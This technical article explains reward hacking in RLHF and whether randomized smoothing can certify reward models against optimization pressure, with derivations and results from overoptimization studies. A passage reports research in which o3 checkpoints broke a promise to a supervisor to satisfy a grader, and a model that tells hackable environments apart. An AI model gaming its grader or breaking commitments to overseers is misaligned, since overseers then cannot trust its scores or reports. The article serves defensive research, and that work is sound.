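# Randomized smoothing as a defense of reward models against optimization pressure

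## Reward models and what happens when a policy optimizes them

A reward model is a learned function that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number meant to measure how good the response is. Developers of language models use reward models because nobody can write down a formula for helpfulness or clarity, and because people are too slow and too expensive to grade every response generated during training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers collect a limited set of human comparisons, fit the reward model to them, and then train a second model, the policy, to produce responses that the reward model scores highly.

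The proxy reward is the score the policy is trained on, and the true reward is the quality that score is meant to measure. The two agree on most ordinary responses. But a reward model fitted to limited data will overrate some responses, and training pushes the policy toward high scores even when they are wrong. If the proxy reward rises while the true reward stalls or falls, this is called reward hacking. Randomized smoothing averages a model's output over random changes to its input. For classifiers, this makes it possible to prove that small input changes cannot alter the answer. It might also protect a reward model against optimization that exploits its errors.

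### Learning a score from comparisons

The usual training data are pairs. A labeler reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one, and the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, turns the picks into scores. It assumes that the probability of preferring response A to response B depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(A) − r(B)]))

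The loss on a pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gives to the labeler's actual choice. Suppose A scores 2.0 and B scores 0.5. The difference of 1.5 gives a 0.82 probability that a labeler prefers A. If the labeler did prefer A, the loss is 0.20 and the training step widens the gap a little. If the labeler preferred B, the loss is 1.70 and the step narrows the gap, with a gradient on the gap about four and a half times as large. Adding ten points to both scores would not change the probability or the losses. Lambert (2025) points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that only differences between scores matter, so the zero of a reward model is arbitrary.

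*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) used this loss for InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that became the template for RLHF. Labelers ranked four to nine responses for each prompt, giving up to 36 pairs. They agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons, and reward models trained on some labelers' rankings predicted the other labelers' choices about 70% of the time. Such a reward model therefore mispredicts roughly three comparisons in ten even before a policy is optimized against it, although much of that error reflects disagreement among the labelers.

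### Training a policy on the score

The standard objective has two terms. For prompts x and responses y that the policy generates, training maximizes the average of

r(x, y) − β · KL(policy ‖ reference)

where the reference is usually the policy as it was before this stage of training. The KL divergence measures how far the policy's distribution over responses has moved from the reference, and β sets the price of moving. The penalty is there because the reward model learned from responses that resemble the reference model's, and its scores become less trustworthy further away. KL divergence also serves as a common measure of optimization pressure, that is, of how hard the policy has searched for high scores. The penalty is no longer universal. Lambert notes that many developers turn it off when they train models to reason on problems whose answers a program can check.

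To climb this objective, most methods use a policy gradient. The policy samples several responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the policy's parameters move in the direction

sum over responses j of A_j · ∇ log π(y_j | x)

Here π(y_j | x) is the probability that the policy gives to response j, the gradient ∇ log π points in the direction that makes that response more likely, and the advantage A_j determines the size of the step and whether it goes in that direction or the opposite one. PPO, an older algorithm, limits how much each update can change the policy and trains a separate network to estimate the expected score. Newer group-relative methods don't use that network. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026) adopts a variant in which the advantage is a response's score minus the average score of all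 the responses sampled for the same prompt.

Ono and colleagues point out that the sign of the advantage alone determines whether one small step, taken in isolation, makes a response more likely. The step changes the response's log-probability by approximately the step size times the advantage times the squared length of the gradient, and neither the step size nor the squared length can be negative.

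A small example shows how an error in the reward model gets into the policy. Suppose four responses deserve scores of 2.0, 1.2, 0.6 and 0.2. Their mean is 1.0, so their advantages are +1.0, +0.2, −0.4 and −0.8. If the reward model overrates the worst response by 1.2 points, scoring it 1.4, the mean rises to 1.3 and the advantages become +0.7, −0.1, −0.7 and +0.1. Training now reinforces the worst response. It also suppresses the second-best one, which the reward model scored correctly, because the error raised the mean above that response's score.

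This update needs only the reward model's scores, not its gradient with respect to the text. The policy finds the overrated responses by sampling them.

### Best-of-n selection

The simplest optimizer, best-of-n selection, requires no training. It draws n responses from a fixed policy, scores them and returns the highest-scoring one. Raising n increases the optimization pressure. Researchers conventionally put the KL divergence from the original policy at log n − (n − 1)/n, although for language models this is in general only an upper bound. The formula gives about 5.9 nats (the unit of KL divergence under natural logarithms) for n = 1,000 and about 10 for n = 60,000.

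Even here, the response with the highest score is disproportionately likely to be one that the reward model overrates, just as the winner of an auction tends to have overpaid because the bidder who most overestimates the item is the most likely to win. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) proved that, under fairly general conditions, the expected true reward of best-of-n either moves in one direction throughout or has exactly one turning point as n grows. The theorem's name, "Inevitability of Reward Hacking", overstates the result, since the theorem also allows true reward to rise steadily. It does rule out a curve that rises, falls and rises again, so if there is a peak, a developer who could measure true reward would know when to stop increasing n.

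### The gold-model experiment

True reward is hard to measure because it would take many human labels at every stage of optimization. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the humans with a reward model of 6 billion parameters. They treated its scores as the true reward and used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses. On these labels they trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimized policies against the small models and tracked the large model's score, which was not used to train the policies. The large model is now known as the gold model. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, explain that the difference in size simulates the fact that human preferences are too complex for a finite network to capture.

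The result was a pair of curves that nearly every later paper on the subject reproduces in some form. The proxy reward climbs throughout. The gold reward climbs with it at first, more slowly, then flattens and turns down. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, Gao and colleagues fitted the gold reward as

best-of-n: d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

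where α is the initial return on optimization and β the rate at which reward hacking eats into it. Under the first formula the gold reward peaks at d = α/2β and is back where it started at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this form from data up to n = 1,000 and then tested it successfully at n = 60,000, which makes it a real prediction and more than a curve drawn through known points.

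Larger reward models had a smaller β, and training on more comparisons also helped, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. Larger policies did not overoptimize faster. The KL penalty acted like early stopping, in that the gold reward depended on how far the policy had moved from its starting point and hardly at all on the size of the penalty. Gao and colleagues warn that the KL finding may be sensitive to their training settings.

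Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline in gold reward to responses outside the range of the training data, where a pattern that the reward model learned no longer holds. For example, if longer answers were better throughout the training data, the reward model may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps. They reason that independent, normally distributed noise in the proxy would not explain the decline. Selecting for a high proxy score would then select partly for noise, but the true reward would still rise. If the noise and the true reward had equal variances, the true reward would rise by half as much as the proxy, on average.

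### What later work found

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) have since run the experiment at a larger scale in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, using a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of up to 4 billion, between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and best-of-n with n up to 8,192. They found that the highest attainable gold reward grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so squaring the size of the dataset raises it by only 41%. The exact form may not hold, because a plain logarithm fits almost equally well for their smallest proxy and they did not train any policies by reinforcement learning. Either form implies that postponing the peak further takes a steeply rising number of labels.

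Another remedy is iterated RLHF, in which developers gather fresh comparisons on the current policy's responses, retrain the reward model and optimize again. The reward model thus learns about the regions the policy has moved into. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds with a gold model of 7 billion parameters. In the first round, the gold score collapsed to negative values beyond a KL divergence of about 200 nats, but by the fourth it stayed positive. The gap between proxy and gold scores narrowed each round, most of all when the reward model was trained on pooled data from every round. Gains flattened after about three rounds, however, and some overoptimization remained under every design tested. Policies that had overoptimized were hard to repair, and restarting each round from the original policy worked more reliably than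 continuing from the previous round's policy.

All these experiments share a limitation that Gao and colleagues stated at the outset. Their policies found high-scoring responses without deliberately manipulating the proxy, which Gao and colleagues thought models of the time were too weak to do. By late 2026 that assumption had become doubtful. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 model from a reinforcement learning run aimed at capabilities, without safety training. They tested for reward-seeking, the disposition to act on beliefs about the grader. The grader is whatever process scores the model's outputs, such as a reward model or an automated test. Reward-seeking differs from reward hacking because a policy can learn a trick that scores well without representing the grader.

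Researchers trained two copies of a model checkpoint, each on a different set of invented documents such as memos, news articles and papers. In one set, the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. In the other, these preferences are reversed. Both copies then faced a coding task in which they had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, but could complete the work only by using it. A late checkpoint broke the promise 87% of the time when trained on documents in which the grader rewards completion, and 9% of the time when trained on those in which it rewards honesty. For an early checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%.

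The trend was less uniform for coding style. Sensitivity to the grader rose on average across 14 evaluations, but on two of the four main ones the increase was smaller and the evidence mixed. Højmark and colleagues also concede that an unnoticed difference between the sets of documents could favor one authority over the other. They cite similar signs from other developers. Anthropic reported that its Claude Fable 5 model internally distinguishes environments that are easier to hack from harder ones, and that the distinction sharpens over training. A defense of reward models now has to account for policies that may have some information about what is scoring them.

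### What a reward model takes as input

Randomized smoothing adds noise to a model's input, and for a language reward model, several representations of the text could serve as that input. The text arrives as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. A lookup table converts each token into a vector, its embedding. The network's layers transform these vectors, and the last layer's vector at the final token summarizes the whole prompt and response. In an ordinary language model, a further layer uses that summary to predict the next token. Ouyang and colleagues replaced this layer with one that outputs a single scalar score, wᵀh + b, where h is the vector of last-layer features at the final token and w and b are learned.

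The kind of noise one can use depends on where in the reward model it is added. Tokens are discrete, so one can delete or replace them but cannot shift them by a small amount. Embeddings are continuous, so one can add Gaussian noise to them, though the resulting vector generally won't correspond to any word. Gaussian noise can also be added to the last-layer features, but the score is a linear function of those features, so noise with a mean of zero cancels exactly when one averages the scores. Reward models for generated images take pixel values, so noise can be added directly to the input. Ono and colleagues perturb the reward model's parameters instead of its input.

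An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a model gives a wrong output. The alteration is small enough that a person would still judge the input as before. The best-known cases are images. For example, imperceptible changes to a photograph of a panda can lead a classifier to label it a gibbon.

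## How randomized smoothing works and what it certifies

Researchers have proposed many defenses against adversarial examples, but stronger attacks have broken most of them. Testing a defense shows only that the attacks tried so far have failed. A certified defense comes with a proof that no change to the input below a stated size can alter the model's answer. Early proofs depended on the details of a network's architecture and did not scale to large networks. Randomized smoothing avoids this problem because its proof uses only the model's outputs on noisy inputs.

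Randomized smoothing turns any classifier f, called the base classifier, into a smoothed classifier g. The input x is a list of numbers, such as pixel values. Noisy copies of x are made by adding independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, the noise level, to each number, and g returns the class that f outputs most often on these copies. The noisy copies of x form a cloud, and those of a slightly altered input x + δ form a second cloud of the same shape, shifted by δ. If δ is short compared with σ, the two clouds overlap almost entirely, so f must give nearly the same mix of answers on both, however erratic it is at individual points.

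### From differential privacy to a tight bound

Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues (2018), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy*, turned this idea into a proof by borrowing from the theory of private databases. A randomized computation A is differentially private if changing one record in a database barely changes the distribution of its outputs. Formally, for any two databases d and d′ that differ in one record, and any set S of outputs,

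P(A(d) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(A(d′) ∈ S) + κ

where ε and κ are small constants. Lecuyer and colleagues treated an image as a database and its pixels as the records. With enough noise, the classifier's average score for each class can change only slightly when someone alters the image slightly. If the top class's lowest possible score still exceeds every other class's highest possible score, the answer cannot change. They also showed that the noise can enter at an internal layer, provided that the earlier layers cannot stretch a change to the input by more than a known factor. This option matters for language reward models, where Gaussian noise has to enter at the embeddings or later, although what a distance between embeddings means for the text is a separate problem.

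Later work kept the method and improved the proof. *Certified Adversarial Robustness with Additive Noise* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2018) replaced the privacy inequality with one based on Rényi divergence, a measure of how far apart two distributions are. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) then gave the best possible bound for Gaussian noise. Suppose there are two classes, σ = 0.5, and the base classifier gives the same answer on 99% of noisy copies. The privacy argument certifies that answer within a distance of about 0.28, the Rényi argument within 0.95, and the bound of Cohen and colleagues within 1.16.

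### Deriving the certificate

Write Φ(t) for the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t, and Φ⁻¹ for the inverse function. Suppose that f outputs class A on noisy copies of x with probability at least p_A, and outputs each other class with probability at most p_B. The theorem of Cohen and colleagues is that g returns A for every input closer to x than

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

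Distance here is Euclidean, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. R is the certified radius.

The proof considers a fixed change δ to x, of length ‖δ‖. We know only how often f outputs A on noisy copies of x, so the proof must cover the worst f consistent with that fact, which is the one that outputs A least often on noisy copies of x + δ. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a result about hypothesis tests, identifies this f.

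For each point z, compare how likely z is as a noisy copy of x + δ with how likely it is as a noisy copy of x. For Gaussian noise, the ratio of the two densities is

exp( δ·(z − x)/σ² − ‖δ‖²/(2σ²) )

The ratio depends only on how far z lies from x in the direction of δ, and it increases in that direction. An adversary who designs f must label as A a set of points with total probability p_A around x, and wants that set to have as little probability as possible around x + δ. The best choice is the points with the lowest ratio, which are all the points on one side of a flat boundary perpendicular to δ. Any other set with the same probability around x would replace some of these points with points that have the same total probability around x but a higher ratio, which would raise the set's probability around x + δ.

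It remains to compute how much probability the worst set keeps. Measure position along δ in units of σ, starting from x. The noisy copies of x then follow a standard normal distribution, so the boundary must sit at Φ⁻¹(p_A) for the set to have probability p_A. The noisy copies of x + δ follow the same distribution shifted by ‖δ‖/σ. They fall in the set with probability

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ)

which is the lowest frequency with which f can output A after the change. The mirror image of this argument shows that any other class has a frequency of at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + ‖δ‖/σ). Class A stays ahead as long as

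Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ > Φ⁻¹(p_B) + ‖δ‖/σ

and solving for ‖δ‖ gives the radius R.

With only two classes, p_B = 1 − p_A and the formula simplifies to R = σΦ⁻¹(p), where p is the probability of the winning class. In the example above, Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33 and σ is 0.5, so R is about 1.16. A change of length 1 could cut the winning class's share of the noisy copies from 99% to 63%, which is still a majority.

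Cohen and colleagues also proved that no formula based on p_A and p_B alone can certify a larger radius. For any δ longer than R, there is a base classifier with these same probabilities and a smoothed version whose prediction changes at x + δ. But a particular smoothed classifier may be far more stable than its certified radius indicates. They construct one that predicts the same class everywhere even though its certified radius at one input is arbitrarily small, so a small radius is not evidence that an attack exists.

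### Estimating the probabilities by sampling

Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it from samples. They first run the base classifier on a small batch of noisy copies, 100 in their experiments, and take the most common class as their guess for A. They then draw a fresh batch, usually of 100,000, and count how often that class recurs. From this count they compute a lower confidence bound on the class's true probability, using the Clopper–Pearson method for proportions. If the bound exceeds one half, the procedure returns the class and the radius σΦ⁻¹(bound); otherwise it abstains. The second batch has to be fresh because the class was chosen for being the most common in the first, so its frequency there tends to overstate its true probability.

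The failure probability α is the maximum chance that a run returns a certificate that does not hold. It is usually set to 0.001, or one in a thousand. Allowing for sampling error reduces the certified radius. If 990 of 1,000 noisy copies agree and σ = 0.5, the lower bound on p is about 0.976 and the certified radius is 0.99, whereas a true probability of 0.99 would give a radius of 1.16. With 99,000 agreements in 100,000 draws, the certified radius is within 0.02 of 1.16.

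Even perfect agreement does not certify an unlimited radius. If the true probability were p, then n draws would all agree with probability pⁿ. A unanimous sample thus rules out only those values of p for which pⁿ is below α, and the lower bound is α^(1/n). The largest radius that n draws can certify is

σΦ⁻¹(α^(1/n))

At α = 0.001, the largest radius that can be certified is about 1.5σ with 100 draws, 2.5σ with 1,000 and 3.8σ with 100,000. Reaching 5σ would take about 24 million draws. Voráček (2024) points out in *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* that with 100 draws the lower bound on p cannot exceed about 0.93, and that this limit explains why plots of certified accuracy usually end in a sudden drop.

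Fixing the number of draws in advance is also inefficient. Ten draws may be enough to show that an input cannot be certified, while 100,000 may be too few in a close case. A developer can't then just draw more and test again, because the first test has already used up the allowed error probability α. Voráček instead uses confidence sequences, which are intervals that remain valid however often one checks them, so sampling can stop as soon as the answer is clear.

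The allowance also applies to each certificate separately. Someone who certifies 1,000 responses and wants a 0.999 chance that every certificate holds can set α to one in a million for each. This lowers the ceiling for 100,000 draws only slightly, from 3.8σ to 3.6σ.

### From labels to scores

A reward model returns a number instead of a class label, so the certificate bounds how much the score can change rather than guaranteeing that the label stays the same. Let r(x) be the base reward, and suppose for now that it always lies between a and b. The smoothed reward s(x) is the average of r over noisy copies of x.

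Differentiating the Gaussian density shows how fast this average can change. As x moves in some direction, s changes at the rate

(1/σ) · E[ Z · r(x + noise) ]

where E denotes the average over the noise, and Z is the noise's component in that direction divided by σ, which is a standard normal variable. The rate is highest if r equals b wherever Z is positive and a wherever Z is negative. The positive part of a standard normal variable averages 1/√(2π), and the negative part averages the same amount below zero. The smoothed reward therefore has a Lipschitz constant, the most it can change per unit of distance, of

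(b − a) / (σ√(2π))

For a score between 0 and 1 and σ = 0.5, this is about 0.80.

Some papers give a constant twice as large. For scores between 0 and 1 and σ = 1, *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) gives √(2/π), or 0.80, while the formula above gives 0.40. The larger constant is valid but loose, because its proof assumes only that the score's absolute value is at most 1, which also allows scores down to −1. Subtracting one half from every score doesn't affect the rate of change, but it lowers the bound on the absolute value to one half, which halves the constant.

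A straight line soon becomes useless as a bound, because it runs past the top of the scale. Salman and colleagues also prove a curved bound that never does. One way to derive it is to turn the score back into a label. Rescale the score to run from 0 to 1, and imagine a random classifier that accepts each input with a probability equal to its rescaled score. Over the noisy copies of x, this classifier accepts with probability q, which is the smoothed score on the new scale. The theorem of Cohen and colleagues allows a random base classifier, so the argument about the flat boundary applies unchanged. Converting back to the original scale gives

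s(x + δ) ≤ a + (b − a) · Φ(Φ⁻¹(q) + ‖δ‖/σ)

and the same expression with a minus sign before ‖δ‖/σ is a lower bound.

Suppose σ = 0.5 and an input has a smoothed score of 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1. A change of length 0.1 can raise the score to at most 0.67 or lower it to no less than 0.52. A change of length 1, which is twice σ, could move the score anywhere between 0.04 and 0.99, so the certificate excludes almost nothing. More noise tightens these bounds. With σ = 2, a change of length 1 could raise a smoothed score of 0.6 to at most 0.77, but the score would then be an average over inputs so corrupted that it may no longer measure quality.

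The curved bound is weak here partly because it uses only the average of the noisy scores. An average of 0.6 could come from scores all close to 0.6 or from a mixture of zeros and ones, and the bound has to allow for the mixture. *CAMP in the Odyssey* (Wang, Moore and colleagues, 2025) uses a finer method to certify the total reward that a game-playing agent earns while an attacker disturbs its observations. The method builds the average from the probabilities of exceeding a series of thresholds, and bounds each probability separately. It also works for a reward model's score. Suppose a developer fixes a threshold of 0.65 in advance, and all 100,000 noisy scores of a response then fall between 0.55 and 0.65. At α = 0.001, the true probability of exceeding 0.65 is at most 0.00007. With σ = 0.5, a change of length 1 can raise this probability to at most 0.035. The smoothed score after the change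 is therefore at most 0.65 + 0.35 × 0.035, or about 0.66, whereas the bound based on the average alone allowed 0.99.

All these bounds apply to the exact average over the noise, but a developer would train a policy on an estimate of it. By Hoeffding's inequality, the average of 100 draws of a score between 0 and 1 has at least a 99.9% chance of being within 0.2 of the exact average. That margin is much wider than the certified change at distance 0.1.

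### Scores without limits

A reward model usually has a linear output layer, so its score has no fixed minimum or maximum. Any limits implied by the network's weights are far too wide to be useful. Without limits, the average scores over noisy copies of two nearby inputs can differ by any amount. Suppose the base reward is one million in a region that contains one in a million noisy copies of x, and zero everywhere else. The smoothed reward at x is then 1. Moving x toward that region by twice the noise level can raise the region's probability to about 0.003 and the smoothed reward to about 2,900. A higher score in the region would make this increase larger, without limit. Sampling would probably not reveal the region, since 100,000 noisy copies of x would all miss it 90% of the time.

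One remedy is to squash the score into a fixed range. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) does this with a method called Preference as Reward (PAR). PAR subtracts the score of a reference response to the same prompt from the new response's score, then applies the sigmoid function from the Bradley–Terry formula. The result is the reward model's estimate of the probability that the new response is preferred to the reference. This probability lies between 0 and 1, so the bounds above apply to its average.

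The noisy scores have to go through the sigmoid before they are averaged. Applying the sigmoid after averaging would also give a number between 0 and 1, but the raw average can jump without limit, which can move the result from near 0 to near 1. The sigmoid also discards information about large differences. A certificate that keeps the sigmoid score between 0.95 and 0.999 allows the raw score to vary between 2.9 and 6.9 points above the reference.

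Fu and colleagues bounded the reward to stabilize training, without smoothing it, and in their experiments this alone made a large difference. They trained a 2-billion-parameter model with PPO. After one pass through the data, the policy trained on raw scores almost never beat its starting point on the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark, while the policy trained with PAR, their bounded reward, won about 71% of comparisons after correcting for length. The benefit was smaller with a group-relative method. An experiment that both bounds and smooths a reward would therefore need a control that only bounds it.

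*Detection as Regression* (Chiang, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) removes the need for limits on the outputs by replacing the average with the median. A few extreme outputs can shift an average by any amount but barely change a median. The paper uses this method to certify object detectors, which output the coordinates of boxes drawn around objects in an image.

The proof reduces the median to a yes-or-no question. For any change no longer than d, let p = Φ(d/σ), and let t be the score that a fraction p of the noisy copies of x fall at or below. Treat "the score is at most t" as a class. By the theorem of Cohen and colleagues, its probability after the change is still at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ), which is exactly one half. The new median therefore cannot exceed t. The same argument from below gives

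percentile 1 − Φ(d/σ) at x ≤ median at x + δ ≤ percentile Φ(d/σ) at x

With σ = 0.5, the median stays between the 42nd and 58th percentiles of the noisy scores around x after a change of length 0.1, and between the 2nd and 98th after a change of length 1. These bounds are tighter when the noisy scores are less spread out. If the scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, a change δ can move the median by at most ‖δ‖/σ points.

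Estimating these percentiles requires only sorting the sampled scores and taking one slightly further out than the percentile, to allow for sampling error. For the change of length 1, with 1,000 draws and α = 0.001, the upper limit is the 991st score in ascending order. The radius has the same ceiling as for labels. With 100 draws, even the highest sampled score is a valid limit only for changes of length up to about 1.5σ.

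Median smoothing also has drawbacks. Unlike the average, the median does not reflect how good or bad the extreme scores are, even when they carry real information. The certificate can also be very loose. Chiang and colleagues attacked their smoothed detector within the certified distance and reduced the share of objects it found by only 1.1%, although the guarantee allowed for a much larger drop.

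### Comparing two responses

Since only differences between reward scores carry meaning, the most useful certificate concerns which of two responses the model prefers. With averaged scores on a common scale, one can apply the curved bound to each response separately. Let q_A and q_B be the smoothed scores of responses A and B, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, with A ahead. If both responses may change by up to d, A stays ahead as long as

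d < (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(q_A) − Φ⁻¹(q_B))

This has the same form as the certificate for labels. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (Anderson, Gautam and Sojoudi, 2022) states that theorem using average scores between 0 and 1 instead of class probabilities. The proof also works for two separate inputs because it bounds each score separately. With σ = 0.5 and smoothed scores of 0.8 and 0.6, the preference holds for changes of up to 0.15 in each response. If only one response can change, the limit doubles to 0.29.

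Voting is an alternative that does not need bounded scores. Each draw adds independent noise to both responses, scores them, and records which one wins. The majority vote is a two-class classifier whose input is the pair of responses, so the radius is σΦ⁻¹(p), where p is the share of draws that response A wins. This radius limits the combined change to both responses. If A wins 99% of draws at σ = 0.5, the certificate covers a change of up to 1.16 in one response while the other stays fixed, or up to 0.82 in each.

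Votes don't always produce a ranking, however. Suppose that under noise, response A scores 2, 4 or 9 with equal probability, B scores 1, 6 or 8, and C scores 3, 5 or 7. Then A beats B in five of the nine combinations, B beats C in five of nine, and C beats A in five of nine. Each of these majority preferences could be certified, but no single score per response would agree with all three. Policy training usually needs such a score. Averages and medians provide one, and a developer who trains on them has to certify preferences by comparing the bounds on those scores.

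### Stability and correctness

Lecuyer and colleagues define a model as robust at an input if small changes to that input do not alter its output. This definition does not require the output to be correct. A reward model that gave every response a score of 7 would be perfectly robust, with an unlimited radius, but useless because it could not distinguish good responses from bad ones.

In their experiments, Cohen and colleagues call a prediction accurate if it matches what the smoothed classifier would return with unlimited sampling, and correct if it matches the true label. On ImageNet, a standard collection of labeled photographs, about 99% of predictions were accurate at σ = 0.25 with 10,000 draws per image, but 30% were accurate but incorrect. Certified accuracy counts only images whose predictions are both certified and correct, and researchers use labels supplied by people to check correctness.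 A policy in training produces new responses that have no such labels.

A certificate for a reward model applies to one response, one noise level and one base reward. With probability at least 1 − α over the sampling, the smoothed reward of every input within a stated distance of that response lies within stated limits. The guarantee does not cover the base reward, and it does not show that the response's own score is right. Suppose a response deserves 0.2 and the smoothed reward model gives it 0.6. With σ = 0.5, the certificate guarantees that any change of length 0.1 leaves the score between 0.52 and 0.67. If the neighboring responses are as poor as this one, the certificate therefore implies that the model overrates them all.

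## The view that smoothing removes the errors a policy exploits

Smoothing helps when a reward model overrates one response but scores nearly all of its neighbors correctly. Averaging over the neighbors then lowers the score to roughly the right level, and a policy trained on the average gains nothing from finding that response. If the model overrates the response and all its neighbors equally, averaging changes nothing. Defenders of this view argue that a policy finds errors in much the same way as an attacker finds adversarial examples, and that such errors are usually narrow, meaning that they disappear under small changes to the input.

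### The policy as an attacker

*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, argues that the RLHF training objective has the same effect as an attacker trying to make the reward model fail, even though nobody wants it to. The paper describes most alignment proposals as a main system that acts in the world plus helper systems that train or check it, such as a reward model. It gives several proposals subjective ratings for the main system's ability and incentive to exploit its helper. For reinforcement learning on a learned reward model, it rates the ability medium, the incentive high and the overall risk high. For imitation learning, in which a model copies demonstrations, it rates the ability medium, the incentive low and the overall risk low to medium. The incentives differ because reinforcement learning rewards exploiting the helper,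 whereas imitation learning only rewards matching the demonstrations.

The attacker doesn't have to be sophisticated. Simple gradient descent can find adversarial examples for networks far more complex than itself. FAR.AI also cites its own attack on KataGo, a superhuman Go program, in which an adversary trained with less than 14% of KataGo's training compute won 97% of games. Reward models for language have shown similar weaknesses, such as giving high scores to gibberish, which is one reason developers add a KL penalty. *Reward Under Attack* (2026) studied process reward models, which score the individual steps of a chain of reasoning. Policies trained on them reached near-perfect scores while their accuracy stagnated, and part of the gain came from stylistic shortcuts.

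The analogy with attacks on image classifiers is imperfect, because researchers who attack classifiers usually limit themselves to small changes. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) points out that an optimizer isn't limited in this way, and that its attacks could be both unforeseen and plainly visible. A certificate that covers small changes therefore doesn't cover everything a policy might do.

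The same paper also gives a reason to value partial protection, arguing that an optimizer may pursue the intended objective instead if gaming the proxy becomes difficult enough. A policy raises its score by whatever means training happens to find, so a defense can succeed without removing every error if it makes the remaining errors harder to find than genuine improvements.

FAR.AI was nevertheless pessimistic about robustness. It estimated a 20% chance that researchers would solve the problem before transformative AI arrives, and preferred training methods that still work when helper models can be exploited. It suggests, for example, periodically returning the policy to an earlier checkpoint and training it again with the current reward model. The reward model can then have weaknesses, as long as the same exploit does not keep working. Smoothing is less ambitious and simpler to apply, since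 it needs no new human labels and, at least in principle, no retraining of the reward model.

### What averaging does to a narrow peak

Suppose that a reward model scores every input correctly except near one point c, where it adds an error of

h · exp(−‖x − c‖² / (2s²))

This is a Gaussian peak of height h and width s. Averaging over Gaussian noise multiplies its height by s/√(s² + σ²) for each dimension of the input, so in d dimensions the error at the center falls to

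h · (s² / (s² + σ²))^(d/2)

With h = 10, s = 0.1 and σ = 0.2, the error falls to 2 in two dimensions and to about 0.003 in ten. It falls further in ten dimensions because a noisy copy picks up the error only if it lands near c in every dimension, and almost no copies do.

Averaging spreads the error over a wider region without changing its total volume, so the peak's width grows from 0.1 to 0.22. In ten dimensions this is harmless, because no input gains more than 0.003.

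A real improvement can survive smoothing. Suppose the reward model also has a broad hill elsewhere, of height 3 and width 2, where responses really are better. In ten dimensions, smoothing lowers the top of this hill only from 3 to 2.85, while it lowers the error's peak from 10 to 0.003, so the policy can now get more reward from real quality than from the error.

However, the outcome depends on the shapes of the error and the broad hill. A direction in which the reward doesn't vary contributes no factor to the formula, so an error that is narrow in one direction and very long in all the others would fall only from 10 to 4.5, however many dimensions there are. Smoothing can also reduce the reward for genuine quality. If the broad hill has a width of 2 in each of 1,000 dimensions, smoothing lowers it from 3 to 0.02, because the typical length of the noise grows with the square root of the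 number of dimensions. A language model's embeddings have thousands of numbers per token. The argument therefore holds only if errors are narrow in many directions and real quality varies quickly in few. That may well be true, but showing it requires measurements on real reward models.

The certificate also rules out high peaks in the smoothed reward that are much narrower than the noise, whatever the base reward looks like. Suppose that scores lie between 0 and 1 and that a response has a smoothed score of 0.98. By the curved bound, every input within 2σ of it has a smoothed score of at least 0.52. A policy can still exploit errors that are wide enough to remain after averaging, and *Reward Under Attack* reports flat, exploitable plateaus in the scores of process reward models.

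### Flattening the reward for generated images

The most direct test of the idea that policies exploit narrow peaks comes from image generation. Kim and Sim (2026), in *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, studied generators that turn random noise into an image in a series of denoising steps. Their training methods pass the reward model's gradient back through the image and into the generator's parameters, whereas policy gradients for language models need only the score. The analogy between policy and attacker is closest here because the generator follows the gradient of the reward with respect to the pixels, which an attacker also uses to construct an adversarial example.

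Kim and Sim cite randomized smoothing as an inspiration, because it makes a fixed model more robust without retraining it. But they replace the average over a neighborhood with the minimum. Their flattened reward is the lowest score within a distance ρ of the image x:

min over ‖ε‖ < ρ of r(x + ε)

Finding the exact minimum would be slow, so they take one step of length ρ in the direction that lowers the score fastest:

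r( x − ρ · ∇r(x) / ‖∇r(x)‖ )

For small ρ, this is approximately r(x) − ρ‖∇r(x)‖, the ordinary score minus a penalty for steepness.

A minimum and an average penalize different things. On an even slope, noise raises the score as often as it lowers it, so the Gaussian average equals the original score, while the minimum within a distance ρ is lower by ρ times the steepness. For the narrow peak above, the minimum within a distance of 0.2 is about 1.4 in any number of dimensions, but the average depends heavily on the number of dimensions. So if the flattened reward works, that is only indirect evidence for Gaussian smoothing.

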